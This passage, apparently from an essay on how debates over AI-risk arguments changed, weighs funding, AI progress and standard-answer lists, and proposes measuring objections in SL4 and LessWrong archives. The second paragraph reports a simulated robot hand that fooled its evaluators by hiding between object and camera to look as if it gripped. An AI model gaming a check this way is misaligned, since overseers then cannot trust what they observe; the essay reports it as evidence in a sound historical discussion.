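Funding explains how widely the arguments spread better than it explains what they said. Yudkowsky had already left politics out of his FAQ in 2001, when the Singularity Institute had almost no money. Funding also did not prevent all criticism, since Adamczewski and Garfinkel both worked at an institute that Bostrom had founded. People who have changed careers because of an argument may become reluctant to look for flaws in it, though Garfinkel's change of mind shows that this reluctance is not universal.

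Progress in AI best explains which objections became more or less common. Claims that machines could never do much lost force as machines did more, and the accusation of hyping a product was hard to make before there were products to sell. Better systems also gave defenders new kinds of evidence. Garfinkel mentioned a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it were gripping an object by placing itself between the object and the camera, a small, harmless version of the deception that Bostrom had only imagined. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study presented in August 2026, examines how safety researchers use such experiments to make speculative risks tangible. Sceptics who once had to argue with thought experiments can now question whether a test was realistic.

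But technology does not explain the timing of the change that Adamczewski and Garfinkel described. Garfinkel pointed out that machine learning had largely overtaken older approaches to AI by the time *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. People could then have reconsidered arguments designed for hand-written AI, but several more years passed before many did. Deference and ready-made answers are plausible reasons for the delay.

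Garfinkel thought somebody should study how the community's views had changed. The public archives of SL4 and LessWrong would allow a fairly direct test of whether the lists contributed to the change. A researcher could choose several objections, count how often people raised each one, and measure how long the replies were before and after an author published a standard answer. If discussion shrank only for the objections with standard answers, and no new evidence about AI had appeared in the meantime, the lists would be the most likely cause. The researcher would then have to read those answers to judge whether discussion shrank because they were good.
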